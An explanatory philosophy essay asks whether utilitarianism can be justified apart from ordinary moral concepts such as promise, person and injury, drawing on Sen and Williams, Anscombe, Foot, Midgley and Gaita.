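# Whether utilitarianism, or any general ethical theory, can be justified apart from its background concepts

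## The question and the ways a theory can depend on other concepts

A general ethical theory uses one or a few principles to explain what makes any act right. Utilitarianism, the best-known example, has only one, the principle of utility. According to this principle, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The principle applies to a tax law and a white lie alike. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome credits Jeremy Bentham with first stating the doctrine clearly, in the eighteenth century, and counts John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick as the leading figures in its later development.

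People who have never heard of the theory settle moral questions in other terms. Someone deciding whether to cancel a visit to a sick friend thinks about what she promised, whether the friend will be hurt, and whether cancelling would be selfish. Philosophers disagree about how these ordinary concepts bear on the general principle, especially whether anyone can justify the principle (give good reason to accept it) without relying on them. Critics say the principle looks empty or foolish without the concepts that give it meaning. Defenders reply that every theory develops from some such background, and that this may not be a flaw.

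Some philosophers doubt that ethics needs a general theory. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that a rational person may hold several values that do not reduce to one another, and that it takes an argument to show that a single criterion must govern all her decisions. They think the case for generality is stronger in public policy, since a complex and open society plausibly needs rules that officials can explain. Williams was the more sceptical of the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he held that ethical life is too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. Still, the appeal of utilitarianism is easy to see. A critic in The New York Review of Books, who thought it had become an obstruction to social progress, granted that it has "a simple core and central notion, easily grasped".

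### Utilitarianism in three claims

Sen and Williams take the doctrine apart into three claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

Consequentialism is the claim that the rightness of an act depends on its outcome, the state of affairs it brings about. J. J. C. Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), noticed that if "the state of having just kept a promise" could count as an outcome, then a person who thinks we must keep promises simply because they are promises would be a utilitarian. The claim would then exclude nothing, so the utilitarian has to leave the keeping of the promise out of the outcome and count only what follows from it, such as the relief of the person who was waiting.

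Welfarism is the claim that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of those in it. Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Bentham measured it by pleasure and pain, while others use the satisfaction of preferences or some other measure.

The last claim, which Sen and Williams call sum-ranking, is that the way to compare outcomes is to add up welfare. Broome writes it as

G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …

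where G is the goodness of the outcome and each g is the welfare of one person. Every g enters the sum with the same weight, whether it belongs to a lord or a peasant. That is what counting equally comes to, and it is a different thing from valuing equality. Take two people and two possible acts. One act leaves them with 6 units of welfare each, a total of 12. The other leaves one of them with 11 and the other with 2, a total of 13. The principle of utility selects the second act. Some economists and philosophers prefer to give extra weight to the worse off, by putting each g through a function that rises more and more slowly before adding. With square roots, for instance, the equal outcome scores about 4.9 and the unequal one about 4.7, and the verdict flips. Someone who holds this view, which philosophers call the priority view, keeps the first two claims and rejects the third.

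Other philosophers keep the second and third claims and reject the first. Rule utilitarians ask which rules would produce the most welfare and call an act right if it follows those rules. Smart defended the direct version, act-utilitarianism, which applies the welfare test to each act separately. Most critics have this version in mind.

Sen and Williams observe that once a utilitarian knows how much welfare each person has, no other fact about that person matters directly to the verdict, including who did what to whom. They compare the role of persons in utilitarianism to that of individual petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption.

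### Thick, thin and background concepts

Most of the words the formula omits are the ones people use in their moral lives. Background concepts are the ordinary moral and practical concepts that a person must already have to understand, apply or accept a theory.

A thick concept, such as cruel, brave or rude, both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a remark rude criticizes it and also says something about what kind of remark it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams introduced the label in 1985 for concepts whose use depends on how the world is and which often also give people reasons to act.

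A thin concept, such as good, right or ought, evaluates something without describing it in much detail. Someone who hears only that Tom did wrong does not know whether he stole a car or forgot a birthday.

The principle of utility is about a thin concept, "right". Philosophers dispute whether people could have thin concepts without thick ones, or thick ones without thin ones. Background concepts include thick ones, but also concepts such as "promise" and "person", which are less plainly terms of praise or blame than "brave" or "cruel".

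### Five kinds of dependence

The claim that a theory "depends on" background concepts may mean at least five things, which an artificial case helps distinguish. Suppose an adult, Nora, can talk about weather, distances and sacks of grain but has no concept of a promise, an injury or a person. Perhaps nobody could learn a language while lacking all these concepts. Somebody tells Nora to maximise welfare.

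Nora first has trouble with the meaning of the words. She understands maximising, because she has dealt with grain. But welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and she has no concept of someone for whom things go well or badly. She also cannot count each person once if she cannot tell where one person stops and the next begins. The example of a broken leg would not help her, because she has no concept of an injury. A theory depends on a concept for its meaning if nobody can understand the theory without that concept. Her case suggests that the principle of utility depends for its meaning on the concept of a person, or something close to it. It is much less clear that the principle depends in this way on the concept of a promise, since a person could apparently understand it without ever having heard of promising.

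Nora now gets a meter that shows a number for every body in the street, higher for pleasure and lower for pain, and her instructor tells her that welfare is the total of the readings. It is debatable whether she then means what other people mean by "welfare", but the instruction has a definite content for her, and she tries to apply it. Last week a neighbour handed her fifty pounds, and Nora made the sounds "I'll pay you back on Friday". On Friday she meets a hungry man whose reading would rise more than the neighbour's if he had the money, so she gives it to him. She has not foreseen that the neighbour was relying on her word, or that others will hear of it and stop lending. Broome describes the same failure on a larger scale, where people break promises whenever a breach seems to do more good, so nobody can trust a promise, the practice collapses, and total welfare falls. Nora therefore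 does badly by the theory's own standard. The theory depends on the concept of a promise for its application if an agent needs that concept to identify her options and foresee their consequences.

One might answer that Nora only lacks data, and that after some years with the meter she would learn which transfers of money lower the readings. An argument by the philosopher John McDowell casts doubt on this answer, at least for thick concepts. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, an outsider who doesn't grasp the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" fails to predict which new cases insiders will call chaste, however many past cases she has observed. The argument may or may not carry over to promises. Thin concepts such as right and obligatory raise a related worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about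 Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, they are so general that people may need thicker terms to work out what to do.

A theory can also depend on background concepts for its evidence. It does so if people use those concepts to make the judgments that support it or count against it. Suppose Nora has become good at prediction and wants to know whether the principle is true. Philosophers commonly test it on cases, and Broome gives a standard one. The police hold a man they know is innocent, but the public believes he is guilty of a terrible crime, and unless the police punish him there will be riots and many deaths. Act-utilitarianism implies that they should punish him. Most people judge that this would be unjust, and many take that judgment as evidence against the theory. Nora sees only one low reading set against many. She has no notion of an injury done to a person who did nothing to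 deserve it, so the case gives her no reason to doubt the theory. She also cannot use the evidence in its favour, such as the common conviction that it is wrong to injure people needlessly. Not every utilitarian accepts that such judgments are the evidence for the theory. Sidgwick thought that people could know the ultimate principles by a kind of intellectual intuition, and on that view verdicts about particular cases matter less.

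Suppose next that Nora believes the principle but still may not care about it. Smart thought that the main task was to get people to care. He held that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, gave up trying to prove utilitarianism, and set out to make it persuasive. He appealed to "generalized benevolence", a disposition to seek happiness or good consequences for all mankind, or perhaps for all sentient beings, which he took to be present in any group with whom it is worth discussing ethics. It is hard to see how Nora could have it, because benevolence is goodwill towards someone and she has only numbers on a dial. A theory depends on background concepts for its power to motivate if people who lacked those concepts would have no reason they could recognise, or no inclination, to act on it.

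The instruction also depends on other concepts for its historical origin. Nora got it from people who had all the concepts she lacks. Bentham, Broome notes, cared less about personal morality than about government and above all the law, and the law of his day already dealt with persons, injuries and contracts. The principle's origin would still depend on those concepts even if Nora managed perfectly well without them.

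### How the kinds come apart

A child usually learns that seven and five make twelve by counting fingers or pebbles. If she later puts seven pebbles with five and counts eleven, she looks for a missing pebble rather than deciding that the sum was wrong. She needed the pebbles to learn arithmetic, but its proof does not seem to depend on them.

The German logician Gottlob Frege drew this distinction in 1884 while disputing the views of Mill, who was a philosopher of mathematics as well as a utilitarian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), Frege granted that people may need some empirical knowledge to learn mathematics, but denied that such knowledge can justify mathematical truths. Kant had made the general point a century earlier in *The Critique of Pure Reason*, where he wrote that all our knowledge begins with experience, but "it by no means follows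 that all arises out of experience". Mill held that all general propositions ultimately rest on experience, so the example will not persuade everyone that arithmetic is independent of counting. But it does show that Mill needed a further argument, because how children learn sums does not settle what justifies them.

Philosophers mark the difference by contrasting the order of discovery, in which people come to hold their beliefs, with the order of justification, in which one belief supports another. The modern form of the contrast comes from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science. *On Reichenbach's Distinction Between "Context of Discovery" and "Context of Justification"* summarizes critics' complaint that he understated what discovery and justification have in common as parts of scientific knowledge.

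A claim may also depend on a concept for its meaning without drawing any support from the beliefs that usually go with it. An atheist, for example, needs the concept of a god in order to deny that there is one. The same is true of moral concepts. Many people understand "lewd" but reject the sexual morality it conveys, and Williams thought that an anthropologist could follow the use of "chaste" by grasping its point in imagination, without sharing it. A theory may also need something for its application that does not help justify it, just as a walker who wants the shortest way home needs a map to find it, though the map is no evidence that the shortest way is best.

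These kinds of dependence are not completely separate. Nobody can knowingly apply a principle she does not understand, so a theory's deliberate application depends on whatever its meaning depends on. If Smart is right that ultimate principles express attitudes, the questions of evidence and motive are also much more closely related than they would be for Sidgwick.

### The isolation objection and the background reply

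A speaker in the Gifford Lectures, a series at the Scottish universities, used the phrase "method of isolation" for moral theorists' habit of considering a moral rule out of context and holding that its authority is self-evident. The isolation objection is the charge that a rule or theory lacks sense, content or point when separated in this way from its background concepts. The simplest form of the objection to utilitarianism is as follows.

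1. The principle of utility has sense, content and point only for people who already have certain background concepts.
2. Nobody can justify a principle that has no sense, content or point.
3. So nobody can justify the principle of utility apart from those background concepts.

The objection is primarily that an ethical theory depends on its background concepts for its meaning. The word "content" also implies that the theory depends on them for its application, and "point" implies that it depends on them for motivation. Some critics add that the evidence for the theory comes from the background too. The argument does not rely on historical dependence.

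The background reply starts from history.

1. Every theory grows out of background concepts, arithmetic included.
2. Arithmetic is justified all the same.
3. So the fact that a theory grew out of background concepts does not by itself count against it, and utilitarianism is no exception.

This reply rests on dependence for origin and on the claim that a theory's origin is separate from the evidence for it. In these simple forms, the two arguments are consistent. To answer the objection, a defender of utilitarianism would have to address meaning and application as well as origin. A critic of the reply would have to show that ethics differs from arithmetic, for instance because the judgments people make with the background concepts remain the only evidence a moral theory can have.

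## The objection that principles lose their sense in isolation

The isolation objection gets most of its force from examples. In the late 1770s Captain Cook's sailors met Polynesians who had relaxed sexual customs but strictly forbade men and women to eat together. When the sailors asked why, the islanders said it was taboo but could explain little more. Some forty years later King Kamehameha II of Hawaii abolished the taboos, and his people gave them up with surprisingly little trouble. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre suggested that the rules had once belonged to a set of beliefs that explained them, and that by Cook's time the islanders had lost the beliefs but kept the rules.

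MacIntyre thought that modern people use "ought" much as those islanders used "taboo". According to *the unravelling of morality* (2014), he held that everyone uses such words without truly understanding them, and that people who argue about war or abortion cannot agree on what would settle the argument. Such disagreement is common, but it is weak evidence that nobody understands the words. Two people who dispute whether a war is just must share some understanding of "just", or they are talking past each other, as MacIntyre suspected they often were.

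Other critics work from other examples, including a dead legal term, a prize pumpkin and the rules of chess. Their arguments have roughly this form in common:

1. A moral word or rule gets its sense, content and point from its surroundings, such as a system of law, a way of life, or the needs that a practice meets.
2. If someone takes the word or rule out of those surroundings and puts nothing in their place, what remains is fatuous.
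3. A general ethical theory takes its principle out of all such surroundings. The principle is supposed to explain every other moral rule, so it cannot rest on any of them.
4. So the principle of a general ethical theory is fatuous.
5. Nobody can justify a fatuous principle.
6. So nobody can justify a general ethical theory.

A utilitarian will resist the third premise. Welfare is closely connected to human needs, so a principle about welfare keeps some of its background concepts. The word "fatuous" is a bigger problem, because it can mean at least three different faults. A principle may be unintelligible, like an order to act "glabrously". It may be intelligible but have no definite content, like "do the appropriate thing". Or it may have definite content but no evident point, like a rule against stepping on the cracks in the pavement.

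Cook's sailors may not have understood the word "taboo", but they understood the ban on eating together well enough to keep it or break it, even though they could not see its point. An example of a rule whose point is hard to see does not show that a principle loses its sense in isolation.

### Whether "ought" has lost its meaning

The best-known charge of unintelligibility comes from Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She wanted philosophers to give up the moral sense of "ought", along with "moral obligation" and "morally wrong", if this was psychologically possible. She accepted the ordinary "ought". A machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it, and a plant ought to have a certain environment because it will not flourish anywhere else. But people who say that someone morally ought to do something usually also imply an absolute verdict on the act, like a court's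 verdict of guilty or not guilty.

Anscombe's explanation is historical. Aristotle could call a man a scoundrel and an act unjust or disgraceful, but he had no general term for the morally forbidden. Christianity took from the Torah the idea that God's law requires virtuous conduct, and over many centuries "ought" acquired the sense of being bound by a law. Later, people gave up the idea of a divine lawgiver whom they had to obey. Anscombe dates the change to the Reformation, when Protestants kept the divine law but taught that God had given it to show people that they were incapable of obeying it. The word "ought" stayed in use and kept its solemn tone. Anscombe compares this to people still calling acts "criminal" after they had abolished and forgotten criminal law and courts. They might still feel something when they used the word, and a philosopher might decide that the feeling gave the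 word its meaning. Anscombe thought that David Hume had found the idea of obligation in this condition.

Anscombe also answered the objection that people reason with the moral "ought". From "everyone ought to keep promises", for example, it seems to follow that Socrates ought to keep his. She compared this with the schema "all men are φ, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is φ", which becomes a real inference only when someone replaces φ with a real predicate. In her view, the moral "ought" was no longer a real predicate and had only "mesmeric force".

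If she is right, the objection applies to much more than utilitarianism. The principle of utility is about which act is right, and "right" in its moral sense would lose its meaning along with "ought". The same would be true of "duty" in Kant's ethics and "obligation" in common-sense morality.

The history is open to doubt. *Moral Rules*, from the Gifford Lectures of a critic of the method of isolation, draws on anthropologists' accounts of several small-scale societies and reports that each had a secular morality, whose virtues and vices did not get their authority from religion. People in cultures remote from Christianity also seem to feel guilt, which involves the thought of having broken an obligation. Anscombe could reply that a people may have strict rules, and feel bad about breaking them, without having a word for an all-purpose moral verdict. Her own example is Aristotle's Greeks.

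Midgley gives a rival history in a footnote to her article *The Game Game* (1974). She writes that the general sense of "obligation" emerged in European thought only in the last two centuries. The first meaning in the Shorter Oxford Dictionary is the act of binding oneself by an oath, promise or contract. "Ought" began as a past tense of "owe". If moral obligation comes from the promise or the debt, then its source still exists, and the comparison with the abolished courts fails. This history has a gap too, because people think they have obligations to strangers to whom they never promised anything. Anscombe considered whether all obligation might come from a contract and objected that nobody can enter a contract without knowing it.

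Even if Anscombe has the history right, words often remain meaningful after people abandon the beliefs that first gave them sense. People talk of lunatics without believing that the moon causes madness. In Anscombe's imagined country, the villagers might go on using "criminal" for anyone who had deliberately done a neighbour serious harm. They might agree about most cases and refuse to trade with the people they called criminals. The word would then still have a sense, though a different one.

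Anscombe considered several candidates for a new sense of this kind. She objected to replacing divine law with the norms of a society because those norms can be terrible. That is a reason not to live by them, but it does not show that "ought" would be meaningless if people used it to refer to them. She had a more logical objection to Kant's idea that a person legislates for himself, which was that legislation requires someone with superior power. She was friendlier to the suggestion that the virtues might be a norm for human beings, as a full set of teeth is, and only insisted that "norm" would then have stopped meaning "law". A defender of "ought" can agree with that, since "ought" would still mean something.

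In etiquette, "ought" plainly makes sense without depending on a god. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot pointed out in 1972 that rules such as "you should not discuss money" apply even to people who have no wish to be polite, but don't give those people a reason to obey. Foot came to think that morality was similar, and that someone who sees no reason to obey it may be a villain without being irrational. She also agreed with Anscombe that an "ought" independent of every institution, practice and point of view was an illusion.

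So the charge of unintelligibility is strongest against one use of "ought", the absolute verdict that supposedly holds even though nobody has given it and no practice supports it. A utilitarian can do without that use. Smart, who took ultimate principles to express attitudes, could invite people to join him in bringing about as much welfare as possible. Anscombe's own paper is compatible with this. She concedes that once people return to the ordinary "ought", somebody can reasonably ask whether committing an injustice might be the best thing to do. She imagines a man answering that "we" ought to commit an unjust act because it is the only way to get something "we" need, and she deplores his answer but has no difficulty understanding it.

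Moral principles without "ought" are often easy to understand. "Reduce suffering" is intelligible to anyone who has been in pain and realises that others can be too. Even a torturer, who does the reverse, understands it. The vocabulary that Anscombe wanted to discard may also be worth repairing. Midgley, in *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*, compares "moral" to a small carpet that people keep pulling around to cover the floor of an enlarged room. She thought it would be wasteful to throw the carpet out before finding where it was most needed.

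### Whether an isolated principle has definite content

The Gifford Lectures' *The Moral Ideal* argues mainly against two philosophers of the early twentieth century, W. D. Ross and G. E. Moore. Ross held that several duties, such as keeping promises and making up for injuries, are self-evident when considered on their own, though a more urgent duty may override any of them. Moore held that certain things are intrinsically good and that the right act produces as much intrinsic good as possible. According to *The Moral Ideal*, the test for intrinsic goodness is whether a thing would still be good if it were the only thing in the universe.

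His practical complaint was that an act that keeps one rule may break another, and an act that achieves one good may sacrifice another. A woman who has promised to visit her mother and then learns that a friend is ill has to decide which claim is more urgent. Telling her to obey the more urgent rule, or to produce the greater amount of good, does not help her much unless somebody can explain how to tell which that is. This is a fair criticism of Ross, who left the weighing to each person's judgment. But it is less damaging to utilitarianism, because the principle of utility includes a method of weighing, which is to add up the figures for each person's welfare once someone has supplied them. It may be impossible to get those figures without using ordinary concepts, and Anscombe thought that Bentham and Mill had overlooked how difficult the concept of pleasure is. But that is an objection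 to the concepts the principle relies on, and a critic would have to argue for it separately.

The lecturer believed that moral rules get their content from a whole way of life. His most detailed evidence comes from Wogeo, a small island off New Guinea with about 900 inhabitants, where the anthropologist Ian Hogbin went to live in 1934. All the islanders agreed in the abstract that theft and adultery were wrong. They disapproved strongly when the victim belonged to the same clan or village, and less when the victim came from another village in the same district. They saw nothing wrong with either act when the victim came from another district, and men boasted of such adulteries. The Trobriand Islanders drew the line differently, in that a Trobriander owed honesty and protection to his exchange partner on the island of Dobu but would cheat other Dobuans without guilt.

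Someone who knew only that the people of Wogeo think theft wrong would therefore have a poor idea of the rule they live by. The lecturer went further and concluded from these cases that the wrongness of theft is not self-evident. If it were, people who understood the concept and thought about it would see that theft is wrong whoever the victim is, and these islanders did not. He rejected the possible reply that the islanders recognised duties to outsiders but were too afraid of outsiders to act on them, because there was no sign that they recognised such duties at all. He also rejected the reply that they did not regard outsiders as human, because they traded with some of them and were often on friendly terms with them.

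He was probably too quick to assume that the islanders had thought enough about the matter. People can use a concept competently for years and miss something that follows from it. In any case, the evidence bears on how people know moral rules, and much less on whether a general principle can have definite content. "Count everyone equally" has a definite scope, which includes people from other districts. The men of Wogeo who boasted of their adulteries were violating the principle, and they could have disagreed with it only if they understood it.

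The lecturer also said that a mathematician checks a colleague's proof step by step and points to the faulty line, while a sensible friend advising someone on a moral problem asks whether he has thought of his relationship with one person, his commitments to another, the effects on two more, and the strain on himself. No single item decides the question. A utilitarian could accept most of this list, because nearly everything on it affects somebody's welfare. The principle of utility requires people to look at the whole situation, and it isolates acts from their circumstances less than Ross's duties do.

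Utilitarianism adds up welfare, so a unit of welfare has the same value wherever it occurs. If welfare is pleasure, the enjoyment a bully gets from humiliating a child counts as much as an equal amount of enjoyment from a piano lesson. Many people think that the bully's enjoyment has no value at all, or makes things worse. They may be right, but they can object only because the principle has a definite implication here.

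### Whether an isolated principle has a point

Foot's examples are about principles that anyone could easily follow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she began her article "Moral Beliefs" (1959) with pride. Someone who believes that his pumpkin has won a prize can be proud of it, but if he learns that another person's pumpkin won, he cannot intelligibly go on being proud of winning. Nor can he intelligibly be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour without some special background, such as recovering from a stroke, which might make it a considerable achievement. Foot then imagined a man who regards it as a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour and praises others for doing it. She argued that this could not be a moral judgment unless he connected the clasping with some human good or harm.

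Her opponents, most prominently R. M. Hare, held that a person's attitude makes a judgment moral, whatever the judgment is about. On Hare's view, roughly, a moral principle is one that a person is prepared to prescribe for everybody in similar circumstances, so even a rule about clasping one's hands could be a moral principle if someone were prepared to prescribe it in this way.

One can question how strict Foot's requirement is. Some religious communities keep rules about food or clothing without knowing of any benefit, and they regard breaking them as a serious wrong. It would be odd to say they are not making a moral judgment. But they can offer a background, such as a divine command or loyalty to their ancestors, while the hand-clasper has none. People can understand his instruction and could follow it with a watch, but they cannot understand why he calls it a duty.

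Midgley argued along similar lines about games. Hare had suggested that the duty to keep promises is part of an institution, which he called "the promising game", and that people who decide not to join it do not have the duty. Midgley asked why anyone obeys the rules of a game. The rulebooks for chess or football leave out the reasons for playing, the choice of opponents and how friendly players expect each other to be. These things matter, since a school can kill a game by making it compulsory.

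Midgley tested the idea that one game would do as well as another by imagining exchanges. People who devote their lives to chess could not switch to halma, a simpler board game, unless they made its rules enormously more complicated. Lawn tennis could not replace football in Glasgow because it involves no team and no physical contact, and players who used their rackets in the spirit of football might kill people. The rules of each game suit a particular need, and Midgley concluded that people do not understand why the rules are binding until they understand the reasons for playing.

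Midgley thought that promising meets a need so basic that people cannot opt out of it. Hare had said that in a society without promises the word "promise" would be a mere noise to everyone except anthropologists. Midgley asked who would pay the anthropologists. The closest she could find to a real society without promises was Dobu, whose people the anthropologist Ruth Benedict had described as making virtues of ill-will and treachery. But treachery works only on people who trust somebody, and one Dobuan trader admitted that he could not double-cross his partners for long, because nobody would ever trust him again.

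These arguments show that a rule can be clear and still leave people wondering why they should follow it. They barely weaken the principle of utility, because nearly everyone can see the point of reducing suffering. Foot asked for a connection with human good or harm, and the principle is only about welfare. Midgley asked for the need behind the rule, and people's need to be free of hunger and pain is as plain as any. Utilitarians have often used the same argument against customs whose defenders could not name anyone who benefited.

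The principle of utility requires more than this, because it makes the total decisive. In the earlier example, it favoured 11 units of welfare for one person and 2 for another over 6 for each. Anyone can see the point of giving the first person five more units, but it is harder to see the point of taking four from the second to raise the total by one, since neither person has the total. A utilitarian will reply that the total only records gains and losses to real people, and that an impartial observer would care about all of them equally. That may be a good reply, but it is an argument about fairness and impartiality, and nobody could understand it by knowing only that pain is bad.

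### The words of a remorseful person

In the preface to the second edition of *Good and Evil*, Raimond Gaita (2004) uses remorse to test what moral theories leave out. He describes remorse as a shocked realisation of what it means to have wronged someone, typically expressed as "My God, what have I done?" He then completes this speech with the formulas of moral philosophers. The utilitarian version is "I have diminished the stock of happiness." Other speakers confess to violating a social compact, rational nature in another person, or principles they have freely chosen, and one laments having ruined his best chances of flourishing. These all sound like parodies, and Gaita thinks philosophers need to explain why, since remorse is one of the times when people are most serious about morality.

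Part of the explanation is that a remark can be true but absurd because nobody needs to make it at that moment. A hospital notice saying "Do not set fire to the patients" would be ridiculous but correct. Theoretical explanations are especially likely to sound wrong in everyday life. Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen in a ratio of two to one, but a thirsty man does not ask for it in those terms. Similarly, a utilitarian offers the principle as an account of what makes acts wrong, and can leave people to express their remorse in their own words.

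Gaita's own vocabulary does not obviously pass the test either. He holds that each human being is infinitely precious, but admits that the word "precious" can sound affected. As an expression of remorse, "My God, what have I done? I have violated the infinite preciousness of a human being" is only slightly better than a version about the stock of happiness.

The language of welfare is not always out of place either. A commentator on Gaita, in *Evil* (2023), writes of having no regret about ending a first marriage but a great deal of remorse for the pain it caused the other person. This remorse is about pain, and it is not comic. The commentator also doubts that murderers and rapists are often haunted by their victims, as Gaita describes. This doubt would matter if Gaita were relying on remorse to prevent crime, but his test requires only the cases in which people feel remorse and see clearly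 what they have done.

Gaita allows that his parodies may be partly unfair, but he insists they reveal that the person who was wronged has been left out. The remorseful person is thinking about the man he killed, while the formula about happiness refers to a stock of happiness. Sen and Williams make a similar point when they compare persons in utilitarianism to petrol tanks.

Gaita makes the point without parody in his example of a Dutchwoman who sheltered three Jews in her home during the war. She was also involved in a plot to kill Hitler, which the plotters would have had to abandon if anyone had discovered the three. She ordered them to leave, and within days all three were murdered. She said she hated Hitler most of all for having made her a murderess.

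She may well have done what the principle of utility required. Killing Hitler might have saved a vast number of lives, and she had to act on the chances as she saw them. If so, "I have diminished the stock of happiness" is not only tactless but, as a judgment on her decision, may be false. A utilitarian can answer that her remorse was natural and admirable, but that she was mistaken if she thought she had acted wrongly. Someone who trusts her remorse will say that she wronged three people even if she increased total happiness. Both understand the principle, but they disagree about whether it is true.

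Of the three charges, only the lack of an evident point does much damage, and it damages some theories far more than others. It is most serious for a view like Hare's, as Foot understood it, because that view allows hand-clasping to be a moral principle with no reason behind it. It is a difficulty for Ross when he calls a duty self-evident and declines to say more, although many people find "because I promised" reason enough. Kantians have to explain why rational nature should matter so much to someone who has just injured a particular person. Utilitarians have no such trouble with welfare itself, since people already care about it, but they have to defend the claim that the sum of welfare settles every question, including what the Dutchwoman owed to the three people in her house.

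## What the principle of utility takes for granted

Before a person can apply the principle of utility, she needs a list of acts to compare, an account of what would follow from each, a measure of welfare, and a view about whose welfare to count. Critics often say that the moral thinking happens during these preparations and that adding up the welfare contributes very little.

Whether they are right depends on the kind of judgment each step requires. A midwife who weighs a baby has to decide whether to take off its blanket first, but this does not make weighing babies a moral activity. If she decides that the baby's pain doesn't matter because the baby will not remember it, she has made a moral judgment. A utilitarian can accept any number of judgments like the one about the blanket, but those like the one about pain are harder to accept, since utilitarians offer their principle to explain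 what makes any act right or wrong.

### The act

Mill did not expect people to calculate the consequences of every act. He thought familiar rules, such as those against murder and theft, contain what people have learned about the effects of such acts, and he called these rules secondary principles. As Anscombe reads him, a person should follow the rule if only one applies to an act, and calculate the act's particular consequences if none applies or several conflict.

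Anscombe objected that almost any act falls under several rules, depending on how one describes it. Suppose a woman breaks the lock on a neighbour's boat, rows out and saves a drowning swimmer. Her act could be described as taking someone's property, damaging it, saving a life, or perhaps risking her own life while her children waited on the beach, and a different rule applies to each description. Anscombe concluded that Mill's theory has no content until he stipulates which descriptions are relevant. She made the same complaint about Kant, saying he was so strict about lying that he never thought of describing a lie as anything else.

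Mill can answer that the rules conflict in this case, so the woman should calculate. But if nearly every act falls under several rules, people will seldom be able to rely on the familiar rules instead of calculating. He could say instead that people usually know which description matters. They do, but they know it because they have learned to see some acts as theft and others as rescue, so Mill would be relying on background concepts to apply his theory.

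Act-utilitarians avoid this difficulty. They compare everything that would happen if the woman rowed out with everything that would happen if she stayed ashore. If she rows out, the swimmer lives and the neighbour needs a new lock, whether people call her a thief or a rescuer. Redescribing the act changes neither outcome, so it cannot change which outcome is better. Anscombe thought that Sidgwick had prepared the way for this version of utilitarianism, and that English moral philosophers from Moore onwards found it fairly obvious that the right action is the one with the best possible consequences. She inferred that, on their view, a man does well if he acts for the best "according to his judgment of the total consequences of this particular action", though she did not claim that any of them had put it exactly that way. She had other objections to this view, but her point about relevant descriptions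 does not apply to it.

An act-utilitarian still has to understand what people are doing. In another of Anscombe's examples, a grocer delivers potatoes that a customer has ordered and sends him a bill. These facts normally mean that the customer owes the grocer money, but only because people have an institution of buying and selling. Even with that institution, he would owe nothing if the delivery were a scene in a film. Anscombe thought no theory could provide for all such special circumstances in advance. So a utilitarian who wants to predict what the grocer will do about an unpaid bill needs the concept of a debt and some skill in using it.

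But she does not have to think that people ought to pay their debts. Anscombe allowed that one can understand "bilking" (cheating a creditor) in a merely factual way, and that this understanding will not affect what one does unless one wants to commit or avoid injustice. On this point, applying the principle requires ordinary concepts, but not the moral beliefs that usually go with them.

### The alternatives

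According to the principle, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would produce more welfare. Applying the principle therefore requires determining which acts are open to the agent, which is harder than it seems.

Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to cover a night shift. If he accepts and stays awake, total welfare will be 10 units. If he refuses, a less experienced colleague will take the shift, and the total will be 6. But the doctor knows that if he accepts, he will go to a party beforehand and sleep through the alarms, and the total will be 0. If the alternatives are accepting and refusing, he should refuse, because accepting would lead to 0. If the alternatives also include accepting and staying awake, he should do that, because it has the highest total, and he cannot do it without accepting.

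Philosophers called actualists say he should refuse, and possibilists say he should accept. Both sides may be utilitarians, and they agree about what the doctor can do and what he will do. They disagree about whether a person's foreseeable failings can relieve him of a duty, which looks like a moral question. So although it makes no difference how people describe a particular act, it can make a difference whether they compare short acts or longer courses of action.

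The list also has to end somewhere. Anscombe pointed out that the circumstances of an actual case may suggest possibilities that nobody could have known about in advance. Most people also leave out some possibilities they do know about. Whittaker, in *R. W. Beardsmore*, discusses the Swansea philosopher's remark that he would not even consider selling his children into slavery. Beardsmore knew that people in some societies had done this, but he denied that he had looked at the various ways of treating children and selected his own. Similarly, a committed doctor may say that she couldn't refuse an emergency call, although nothing physically prevents her from doing so.

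An act-utilitarian must count selling the children among a parent's options, because the parent could do it. She expects it to rank near the bottom, and she may be glad that parents never consider it, since a father who regularly calculated what he could sell his children for would probably be a bad father. But she cannot agree with Beardsmore that the question never properly arises, because on her view the sale would be right if the total utility were high enough. Excluding an act because it is unthinkable is a moral judgment, and so is the utilitarian's insistence on considering every possible act.

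### The consequences

Smart excluded the mere keeping of a promise from an act's outcome so that his theory would not be compatible with everyone's moral views. This exclusion does not settle which later events belong to an act or how much they matter to someone judging it.

Sidgwick defined intention so that a person intends every consequence he foresees. Anscombe accused him of making a large moral decision while appearing only to define a word. She thought the definition was plainly wrong, but that many philosophers had accepted the moral thesis behind it, that a person is just as responsible for an effect he merely foresees as for one he intends.

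Anscombe tests the thesis on a man who supports a child. It would be bad for him to stop because he was tired of it, or to put pressure on somebody. Suppose he must choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, where he will be unable to support anyone. If the thesis is right, he is equally responsible for the child's loss in all these cases, so he has to weigh that loss against the disgraceful act, and he may well choose the act. Anscombe believed that this reasoning made respectable what people had once recognised as temptation. In her view, a man is responsible for the bad consequences of his bad acts but gets no credit for their good consequences, and he is not responsible for the bad consequences of his good acts.

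Anscombe's rule requires a person to know which acts are bad before looking at their consequences, so a utilitarian cannot accept it. But a utilitarian can distinguish between whether an act was right and whether to blame the person who did it. She might say that the man should keep supporting the child if that does most good, and still think much better of a father who goes to prison reluctantly than of one who walks out. This distinction makes the utilitarian position less crude than Anscombe suggests, but it does not make it morally neutral. Someone who counts foreseen and intended harms alike is taking a side in a moral dispute, as Anscombe is.

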